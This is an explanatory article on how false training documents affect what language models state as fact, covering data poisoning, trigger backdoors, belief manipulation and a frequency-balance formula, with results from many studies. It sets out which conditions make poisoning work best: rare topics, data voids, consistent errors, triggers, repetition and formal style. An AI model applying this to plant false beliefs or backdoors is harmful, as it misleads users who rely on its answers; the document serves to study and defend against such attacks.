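# When a few false documents can and cannot change what a language model takes to be fact

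## What is the argument that a few false documents do little harm?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their factual knowledge from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Some of that text is wrong because writers make mistakes, pages go out of date, and people sometimes put false material online so that a model will learn from it, which researchers call *poisoning*. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who discuss uploading corrupted material in the hope that future models will absorb it. According to the article, corrupting a commercial system takes considerably more than one misleading Wikipedia paragraph, because companies filter and clean their data. A simpler reason to expect little harm from a few false documents would hold even without filtering.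 A *false document*, meaning a training document that gives a wrong answer to a factual question, usually has *competing documents*, which bear on the same question and give the correct answer, and a well-known fact has a great many of them.

### How a model learns a fact

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability than before. For example, training on a page that says "The founding year of Microsoft is 1975" makes 1975 slightly more probable after the words "The founding year of Microsoft is". Training on a page that says 1972 instead makes 1972 slightly more probable and 1975 slightly less. The procedure does not check whether either page is true.

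*Pretraining*, the first and longest stage, repeats this over a very large body of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts the amount at trillions of tokens. A model trained on the year often enough will complete the sentence with 1975 without being given a document. Whatever it can state from its weights alone is its *stored knowledge*. *Continued pretraining* trains a finished model on new text with the same next-token objective, for instance on a batch of recent business news that mentions Microsoft.

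*Fine-tuning* is a later, smaller round of training that shapes how the model answers or adapts it to a task. For example, it teaches the model to reply to "When did Microsoft start?" with a year instead of another question. The model seems to have most of its knowledge by then. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that a few hundred wrong answers, used as examples of what to avoid, improved a model's accuracy more than thousands of correct ones did. Wrong answers to some questions can hardly supply the right answers to others, so the paper concludes that the model already had the knowledge.

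A model can also answer from text in its prompt. In *retrieval*, a system fetches documents, for example by web search, and adds them to the prompt, so 1975 may come from a fetched page rather than the weights. The two sources can conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) put false facts into prompts and found that models give the memorised answer more often when the subject of the fact is common in the training data.

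### The four premises

The argument that a few false documents do little harm rests on four premises:

1. A model's answer to a question reflects the training documents that bear on that question.
2. For most familiar questions, these documents are numerous.
3. The correct ones agree with each other.
4. The false ones are few, and each counts for no more than any other document.

If all four hold, the model writes the correct answer, 1975, because ten thousand pages support that date and only ten support 1972. The ten pages still make 1972 a little more probable than it would otherwise have been, but not by enough to change the answer.

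There is decent evidence that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on the number of related documents in its pretraining data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy rises with that number. It also cites an experiment in which removing the related documents lowered accuracy, so the link is probably not a coincidence. But the link is loose. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a small model through pretraining and found that it recalled frequent facts better overall, but forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Retrieval undermines the argument more, because the answer may then depend on a few fetched pages. In tests reported in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), several open models often repeated answers planted in such pages, while gpt-5-mini mostly abstained.

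The argument assumes that many documents state the same fact, which is true of basic facts about Microsoft but not of a three-person firm whose founding year appears on only two web pages. Two false pages would equal the number of true ones. Such *rare topics* are easier to corrupt, and in a *data void*, where almost no reliable text exists, the first person to write about the topic supplies the answer. An even more extreme case is a *trigger*, a specific string that hardly occurs in clean text. If a document teaches a model what to do after that string, almost no other documents will show the model anything different.

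Agreement matters because honest errors tend to differ from one another. Suppose half of all pages give the correct year, 1975, and the other half divide evenly among five wrong years. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 1975 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.1, so 1975 would still be the most probable answer. That advantage disappears when the errors agree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models tend to prefer correct answers even when their training text contradicts itself, and identifies internally consistent errors as a case where this may fail. A planted falsehood is usually consistent, since every copy gives the same wrong year. Correct documents can also disagree, for example when a company has merged twice and has several defensible founding dates.

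The last premise concerns both the number of false documents and their weight, and it can be wrong about either. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media, often with the primary purpose of getting false claims into AI models. Such outlets can publish more than a few documents. Documents also differ in weight, because developers draw on some sources more often than others. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, mentions repeating documents from the most reliable sources to improve accuracy. This helps as long as those sources are right, but it also repeats any errors they contain. Timing may matter too, if a false document changes the model more during continued pretraining or fine-tuning than it would have earlier.

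### Three ways of measuring the damage

Whether a false document "works" depends on what a study counts as success. The most natural test is to ask the model a question and read its answer. Grading needs care, because a reply can contain both the true and the false answer, and a search for the false string would misclassify it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, had two people label 660 generated answers about capital cities, and they agreed on 656. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used another language model to grade open-ended answers and averaged the result with two other metrics. That average can't be compared directly with a count of false answers.

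Many studies use a *preference measure* instead, a test of which of two given answers the model finds more probable. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the brands reversed. Tian and Rizoiu put the preference for a false answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\exp \bar{L}(\text{false})}{\exp \bar{L}(\text{true}) + \exp \bar{L}(\text{false})}$$

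Here $\bar{L}$ is the average log probability per token of an answer, and the false answer counts as the preferred one when $r$ is above 0.5. Suppose that, after "The founding year of Microsoft is", a model gives the false answer, 1972, a probability of 0.03 and the correct answer, 1975, a probability of 0.02. Then $r$ is 0.6, which counts as a success in the study, although the model would write neither year 95% of the time.

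Preference measures can also make a model look sounder than it is. In the case of the five wrong years, 1975 beats each rival by 0.5 to 0.1, and a pairwise test would report a clear preference for the truth in a model that had done nothing except copy an even split. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* removes this effect by comparing the correct answer with all the wrong ones together:

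$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

For the Microsoft example, the share is exactly 0.5. In actual models too, the preferred answer can differ from the written one. In three of the model families that Tian and Rizoiu examined, some replies asserted the false capital even though the true one scored higher. No reply asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher.

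Two studies have tested whether a false claim affects later tasks that depend on it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how deeply models absorb implanted facts, testing the models on later tasks and under challenge. Tian and Rizoiu used a game. They continued the training of eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a thousand statements per country, and trained matched copies on the true statements. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picked whichever of eight city cards best fitted the answers. The false capital won 95.8 to 100% of the direct preference tests, but in the game the false training raised the share of picks that landed on it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

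The picking rule tolerates one wrong answer in seven, which explains part of that gap but not all of it. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model chose the false side 42.4% of the time after false training, against 27 to 29% after true training. That is a real shift, but 42.4% is still far from the near-total preference in the direct test. Repetitive training text may explain some of the rest. The capital statements followed fixed templates, and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models which had learned a fact from one repeated statement applied it less accurately than models which had seen it in varied forms.

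The direct answer can also mislead in the other direction. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then retrained them on the truth. The models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but they won the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models with no false training won 88.4% of the time after the same retraining. These results come from three runs of one model. The harm was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, with 82.7% of games won after retraining. That setup is closer to ordinary training data, where a false document rarely replaces the correct ones.

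Real misinformation usually contains more than one checkable detail. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police said that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them on charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a test that looked for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

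### Planting a behaviour and overturning a fact

People discussing poisoning often confuse whether a small number of documents can teach a model any planted behaviour with whether they can overturn an established fact. A small number can teach at least simple behaviours. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. It doesn't follow that 250 documents could change the year a model gives for Microsoft's founding, because clean text contains a great deal about Microsoft and next to nothing about what should come after the trigger. Souly and colleagues describe their experiments as covering a narrow subset of backdoors.

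Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of change in one study. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, used no trigger and aimed to change what the model tells every user, for example by making it say that California is larger than Texas. For their main results, they gave each attack 0.1% of the pretraining text. That is 100 million tokens out of 100 billion, far more than a few documents contain.

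Some experiments without a trigger still provide little evidence about established facts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted claims that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned models preferred the promoted brand 3 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After instruction fine-tuning, the difference was at most 9 points. The clean models preferred the promoted brand 52 to 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so there was no settled answer to overturn. The result is better read as a measure of how easily a model's preference shifts when the training text is roughly balanced.

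Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer to the second question. It continued pretraining models on text that contradicted facts they had already learned. More than 55% of responses flipped from the correct answer to the false one, but at false shares of 50 to 100%, so the false text was not a minority. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) varied the number of documents instead. It trained a finished model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts and measured how often the model accepted them. The rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with a hundred and 0.32 with five hundred. A single document had little effect, and the last four hundred added only 0.04. In both experiments, the false text came after the original pretraining, when the model had already learned from the correct documents and they were no longer competing for the same updates.

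## Why does training favour the answer that most documents give?

When a training run includes both true and false documents about the same question, each document changes the model's probabilities a little. The changes partly cancel, and a short calculation shows where the probabilities settle.

### The balance between two answers

Suppose that only two years, 1975 and 1972, can follow the words "The founding year of Microsoft is". The model computes a *score* for each year, which can be any number, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

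$$p = \frac{e^{s_F}}{e^{s_F} + e^{s_C}}$$

Here $s_F$ is the score of the false answer, 1972, and $s_C$ is the score of the correct answer, 1975. The probability of 1972 is $p$, and the probability of 1975 is $1-p$.

Training adjusts the model to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each page is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that page's answer. If the model gives probability $p$ to 1972 and $1-p$ to 1975, a page that says 1972 has a loss of $-\ln p$ and a page that says 1975 has a loss of $-\ln(1-p)$. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this loss from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable.

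To lower the loss, training moves each score against the slope of the loss. That slope is the predicted probability minus the target, as the online notes *cross entropy* show, where the target is 1 for the answer on the page and 0 for the other answer. For the score of 1972, the slope is therefore $p-1$ on a false page and $p$ on a correct page. So each false page pushes the score up by $1-p$ and each correct page pushes it down by $p$, in both cases multiplied by the same small step size. With $F$ false pages and $C$ correct ones, the net push is

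$$F(1-p) - Cp$$

which is zero when

$$p = \frac{F}{F+C}$$

Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish trigger with 250 documents, so take 250 false pages about Microsoft and set them against 10,000 correct ones. The formula gives $p = 250/10{,}250$, or about 2.4%. Training also returns to this value from either side:

| Probability of 1972 | Push up from 250 false pages | Push down from 10,000 correct pages | Net push |
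|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 247.5 | 100 | 147.5 up |
| 2.44% | 243.9 | 243.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 225 | 1,000 | 775 down |

The correct pages never drive $p$, the probability of the false answer, to zero. If $p$ fell to 0.1%, the model would predict the 10,000 correct pages slightly better and the 250 false ones much worse, and the average loss per page would rise from 0.115 to 0.169.

With more than two answers, the same calculation gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents, as the earlier example of five wrong years assumed. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* calls a model that behaves like this *frequency-matching*. As a simplification, the formula gives every document the same weight.

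### Only documents on the same question count

A page about volcanoes contains neither the question nor either answer, so it adds nothing to $F$ or $C$. People often judge an attack by its *poisoning rate*, the poisoned share of all training text, which does depend on such pages. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 false pages are 0.000025% of the total. Adding another billion pages on other subjects would halve that rate, but the formula would still give 1972 a probability of 2.4%. Adding 10,000 more correct pages about Microsoft's founding would hardly change the rate but would cut the probability to 1.2%.

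For an obscure company with ten correct pages, the same 250 false pages would give the wrong year a probability of 96%. With no correct pages, which is close to the situation after a trigger, the wrong year would have a probability of 100%.

### Choosing an answer and sampling one

If 1975 has a probability of 97.6% and the false answer 2.4%, a system that always writes the most probable answer will write 1975 every time. Changing that would take more than 10,000 false pages. Few well-known facts have more false pages than correct ones, so an answer chosen this way is almost always correct.

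Many systems *sample* instead, which means they draw an answer at random according to its probability. The model would then write 1972 once in 41 attempts. If a million people asked the question, about 24,000 would get the wrong year, even though the model gives the right one a much higher probability.

Developers can change these odds with a setting called *temperature*, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds at 1 to 40. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 1 to 1,600, so the false answer almost never appears, while a temperature above 1 makes it more common. How often users see a false answer that few documents give therefore depends on this setting as well as on the training data.

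### Do surprising documents count for more?

A false page causes a larger update than another correct page, because the model gave its answer a lower probability. When $p$ is 2.4%, the update from a false page has a strength of 0.976 and the update from a correct page has a strength of 0.024, so the false page's update is forty times as large. But there are also forty times as many correct pages, so the two effects cancel. The formula already includes the larger updates, and without them the false answer would end up well below 2.4%.

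The advantage also shrinks as the false answer becomes more probable. If $p$ reached 50%, a false page and a correct page would move it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the 10,000 correct pages would easily outweigh the 250 false ones. At the balance point, one more false page raises $p$ by about 0.01 percentage points.

A large update could still matter if later training didn't reverse it, as when the false page is among the last the model sees. A page in the middle of a long run matters only to the extent that its effect survives the training that follows.

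### How single exposures add up and fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this directly. They used OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions and training data are public, so they could resume its pretraining from several points and add text. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts would be new to the model. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, a hundred training steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different wording, and the last forty appeared once. Each step covered about four million tokens, nearly all of them ordinary training text. They then trained the model for 1,500 more steps on ordinary text alone.

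The log probability of a key phrase in test sentences, measured at every training step, jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated. The first exposure produced the largest gain and later exposures produced roughly equal ones, which gives some support to the objection about surprising documents. But raising a phrase's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is a large gain in log probability, and the model would still almost never write the phrase.

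To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues tracked the fraction $R$ of the peak gain that was left $t$ steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. It fell in proportion to the logarithm of the time:

$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The paper calls this a power law, although the fitted line is logarithmic. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with training resumed after 500 billion tokens, $a$ was between 0.21 and 0.25 on sentences that repeated or reworded a passage. When $a$ is 0.25, half of the peak gain disappears between steps 10 and 1,000. Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but those jumps faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level.

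If the fitted lines continue, the gain reaches zero after roughly 90 to 760 billion tokens, depending on the type of test sentence and whether the copies were identical. This is a long extrapolation, since ordinary training after the last exposure covered only about six billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold*, an interval between exposures to a fact beyond which the gains never accumulate, because the model loses each one before the next exposure.

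The threshold suggests that the formula may overstate the effect of a very small number of false pages in the Microsoft example. If the pages were spread evenly over a training run of ten trillion tokens, one of the 10,000 correct pages would appear every billion tokens and one of the 250 false pages every 40 billion. Both intervals are below the estimated threshold. If there were only ten false pages, one would appear every trillion tokens, and most or all of the gain from the previous one would be gone by then. This is only an inference, because no document in the experiment contradicted the invented facts, and Chang and colleagues measured probabilities without testing what the model wrote.

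The fading also qualifies the claim that the rest of the corpus can be ignored. The text that followed the passages about Mars was unrelated to them, but training on it still reduced the gains. So unrelated documents do affect a stored answer, true or false, even though they favour neither side. Batch size matters too. When Chang and colleagues used batches one-sixteenth of the normal size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the effect faded much sooner and was estimated to reach zero after between about 2 and 9 billion tokens.

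Later studies have mostly accepted this account of gain and decay. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) builds on it, but notes that researchers still disagree about the role of repetition. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used it to control what a model learned. During pretraining, an algorithm tested how well the model knew some fictional facts and adjusted the amount of inserted text every thousand steps to make up for forgetting. The final model had learned the facts, although its measured knowledge of them fluctuated a great deal during training.

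However, more exposures do not always help. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) inserted facts between 10 and 10,000 times into training runs of 58 billion tokens. Past a certain number of repetitions, recall of the inserted facts fell, eventually below that of models that had never seen them. In larger models, the decline began after fewer repetitions. The formula does not predict this decline, since a larger $F$ always gives a larger $p$.

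### Where real models depart from the formula

The formula describes a model that has room for every fact and trains until it stops changing. In such a model, a fact that no document contradicts would have a probability of 1, however rarely it appeared. Real models fall far short of that. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. They then had each model rank statements that gave different answers. The models were right 79 to 89% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, but only 26 to 33% of the time on less frequent facts.

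Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results, in which the chance of a correct answer after $x$ occurrences is

$$1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that a model learns more from each occurrence, and the best model had an $\alpha$ of 0.12. For that model, the curve gives a 34% chance after ten occurrences, 49% after a hundred and 62% after a thousand. The curve is a rough guide at best, because the model scored 85% on facts above the 1,024 mark. The sentence count is also rough, because a sentence can mention an aircraft and its manufacturer without saying who made it. Still, the results suggest that a small model needs many exposures to a fact before it can state it reliably, even when no false claims compete with it. A false claim presumably needs repetition too, so anyone with only a few documents is at a disadvantage.

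The models differed mainly on rare facts, and their accuracy on frequent ones was similar regardless of size. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found the link between frequency and recall in early versions of OLMo, and the link grew stronger as training went on.

A model may not retain facts from documents it is trained on at the very beginning, though. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people. It first learned general patterns, such as how common each university was, then stopped improving for a long stretch before it began to learn which person had attended which university. During the pause, the model was developing the internal connections that link a name to the facts about it. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain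 what it was trained on before the pause ended. This should affect true and false documents alike if they are evenly mixed throughout training; otherwise, $F$ and $C$ should leave out the earliest documents. *LMEnt* likewise suggests when a fact first appears as one reason why its frequency alone does not predict whether a model learns it.

Training for longer on the same documents isn't a reliable way to reach the balance point either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a hundred passes over one set of documents, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The loss averages over every word in a document, and only a few of those words state the fact.

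A model might answer "When did Microsoft start?" correctly and still get the year wrong in a different context. The formula leaves this out because it gives 1972 a single score, however the sentence is worded. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example: asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may pick Einstein, because texts about relativity mention him so often. In their tests of eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate on questions about pairs of similar scientists ranged from 2.5 to 37%. Many errors persisted even when the model answered the underlying factual questions correctly on their own. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the frequency of associations in the training data, but their theory assumes that frequencies can stand in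 for a model's probabilities, and they did not count documents to check. If they are right, the relevant number is sometimes how often two names appear together, rather than how many documents answer the question.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) provides some direct evidence that conflicting documents leave a model divided. Pham and colleagues continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 people, the training text included two biographies that named different universities or employers. Comparison models were trained on only one of the two. The researchers then measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. In the final layers of GPT-2 XL, entropy fell towards 0 in the comparison model and rose towards 1 in the model trained on conflicting biographies. The other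 three models showed a similar pattern. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers, which is what the formula gives for one document on each side. But these are averages over many people, so the split may not have been even for each person. The experiment also did not test unequal numbers of documents, such as 250 against 10,000.

A broader test is whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and recorded the share of the largest group. If the model is well calibrated, answers that 70% of the samples agree on should be right about 70% of the time. This held quite well for models that had only been through pretraining, as long as the answers were short. Their explanation is much like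 that of the balance point above. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its samples agreed at 70%, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. However, their test compares answers with the truth across many questions, not with the documents on any one question, so it supports the reasoning behind the formula more than the formula itself.

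The match broke down after the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models follow instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. The 2.4% is therefore a prediction about a model that has only been pretrained, and a finished chatbot could give the false answer more or less often.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows how far current models' answers can depart from word frequencies in text. It collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as vegetables. The most common answer in a category accounted for 63% of the total on average, but would have accounted for only 12% if the same answers had been drawn in proportion to how often the words occur in text. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot" but made up just 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. The comparison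 with a founding year is loose, because none of these questions has a correct answer and word counts include many sentences that have nothing to do with naming a vegetable. If finished models concentrate on one answer in the same way when asked for facts, a false answer with a 2.4% share would probably appear less often than once in 41 attempts. However, the answer they concentrate on may not be the one that most documents give.

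## Does training favour the truth when the numbers are equal?

The balance formula gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents, whether the answer is true or false. The correct answer can still be the most probable when most documents are wrong, if the wrong ones give different answers. Suppose 40 documents give the correct founding year for a company and another 60 are split evenly among ten wrong years. The correct year gets a probability of 40% and each wrong year gets 6%, so a system that always writes the most probable answer will be right every time. If all 60 gave the same wrong year, that year would get 60% and the system would be wrong every time.

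This is *vote splitting*, as when several similar candidates divide a majority between them. With ten equally common wrong answers, the correct one leads if more than one document in eleven supports it. But the lead doesn't show that training favours the truth. The ten wrong years together still have a probability of 60%, so a system that samples its answers will usually write one of them. An experiment has to rule out vote splitting to find out whether true statements have an advantage beyond their number.

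### An experiment with equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a preprint by Konstantin Krestnikov, tests this with mathematics. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the incorrect solution might contain a subtraction error and end with 2x + 11. In another version, the same false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

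Krestnikov scored each model by the correct solution's share of the total probability. The total included every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, an average of about twelve per problem. A model that copied its training frequencies would score exactly 50%. For comparison, Krestnikov also ran the usual pairwise test against a single wrong solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution's share of probability | Random errors: pairwise tests won by the correct solution | One false rule: correct solution's share of probability |
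|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The pairwise test suggests a strong preference for the truth at every model size, but the summed probabilities show only a modest preference, and only in the largest model. Its 59 to 41 split from equal numbers means that each correct solution counted about 1.4 times as much as an incorrect one. At that ratio, the model would still favour a single false answer that appeared twice as often as the true one.

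Small models put some probability on solutions that never appear in their training text, so the low shares in the smaller models don't mean that those models favour errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model gave correct solutions only 64.1% of the probability, while the largest gave them 99.7%. A slight preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models. On a separately generated set of problems, the preference appeared in models with 12 million or more parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

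The correct solutions had no advantage over errors that followed one false rule. The correct solutions' share was slightly below half, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3%.

Random and consistent errors also had different effects on what the models wrote. On 500 problems, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models got 52.8% right when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with consistent ones. Vote splitting could explain this gap, because the models always wrote the most probable next token.

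### Which errors lose ground?

Krestnikov originally explained the results in terms of compression. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the training text. One correct rule covers many problems, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct rule should take less space to store. A single false rule should take about as much space as the correct one, which would explain why neither has an advantage. The account also implies that more complicated systems of errors should be at a greater disadvantage, but the two experiments Krestnikov designed to show this did not support it.

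In the first, the training text used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79.1% of pairwise tests instead of 47.0%, and with ten rules it won 90.1%. But its share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so the jump from one rule to two came from the false solutions splitting the remaining probability between them. An earlier version of the preprint treated that jump as its main evidence.

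The second experiment used one false rule but varied how much a model had to memorise to apply it. The rule added a number from a fixed table to a product, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov compared it only with the error in the training text. When he included every error the table could have produced, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not fully learned which entry applied, so they spread their probability over many entries.

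The one-entry table also produced an exception to the main finding. Although the table amounts to a single consistent rule, the correct solution still had a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In the current version of the preprint, he withdraws the claim that more complicated errors do worse against the correct solution, and treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured.

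A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scored correct solutions against the same kind of list each time, with about 17 possible errors per problem. Only the way the training text chose among those errors changed:

| How the training text chose the error | Correct solution's share of probability |
|---|---|
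| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct solution had an advantage only when the models couldn't predict which error would appear. The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the error that the one-digit pattern selected, the correct solution still had 64 to 72% of the probability. The models may have been less sure of the correct solution, and the versions of the training text did not contain the same problems.

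If the advantage depends on predictability, it may not extend to facts such as a founding year. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, but nothing in the name Microsoft implies 1975. A model has to memorise the year, and a wrong year that every false document repeats is just as easy to memorise as the right one.

Krestnikov also tried to repeat the experiment on ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replacing names, places, dates and similar details in half of the training text. When the replacement was consistent, for example with Japan in place of France everywhere, the models assigned the original paragraph a higher probability in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs. With random replacements, the figure was about 70%, but that isn't evidence of a preference for the truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced details, so it had a huge number of possible false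 versions, and a model that merely copied frequencies would have assigned the original a higher probability in almost every pair. Using paragraphs with only one detail to replace didn't solve the problem, because each still had about 2,800 false versions. Even a model trained on unaltered text assigned the correct version only 5.6% of the probability.

### When errors outnumber correct solutions

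Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on several different random errors for each correct solution. Although the errors were in the majority, the correct solution received more of the probability than its frequency would predict. With two errors per correct solution, it received 44.9% rather than 33.3%, and with four, it received 36.1% rather than 20%. Differences in length explained part of the excess, but among solutions of equal length, the correct one still received 40.9% and 31.4%.

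The smallest model usually preferred consistent errors once they were in the majority. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when these errors made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Vote splitting can't affect these figures, because each problem had only one false solution. The result matches the example of 60 documents that agree on a wrong year.

All of this evidence comes from one author's preprint, and most of it concerns artificial mathematics. Krestnikov tested models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots and makes no claims about commercial models. Truth's advantage over random errors may also depend on a model's design. A 413-million-parameter model based on GPT-2 barely showed it, at 51.2%, while a newer design of almost the same size reached 56.8%.

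### Does formal writing count for more?

In the mathematics experiments, the true and false solutions had the same style. On the web, true and false documents often differ in style, and a model might learn more readily from a newspaper article than from a social media post. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. The model favoured the newspaper version over one written like a novel in 63.9% of comparisons, and over one written like a social media post in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled text over badly spelled text in 59.5%.

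The people were invented, so neither version was true, and a false claim in polished newspaper prose would presumably get the same benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style when text in that style tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added neutral biographies that supported the first group nine times as often as the second. The model then also favoured the first group on people for whom each side had a single biography. When the added biographies were evenly divided, it had no preference.

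The same method could change existing preferences. When support was evenly divided, the model lost its preference for newspaper style over novels, and when support favoured the novels nine to one, it preferred the novels. If models acquire their preferences this way in pretraining, a formal style mostly adds weight to documents that resemble those on the majority side. However, Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, because repeating the experiment in pretraining would have cost too much.

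Newer studies have looked at the style and source of claims in prompts. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 kinds of wording. Formal language and appeals to authority were especially persuasive, but so were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and the tone adults use with small children. Formality therefore can't be the whole explanation.

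In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, company or place, each attributed to a different source. Eleven models favoured descriptions from both government agencies and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less favoured source could reverse that preference. Since both studies put the claims in the prompt, they don't show how much a document influences a model during training.

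### When most people make the same mistake

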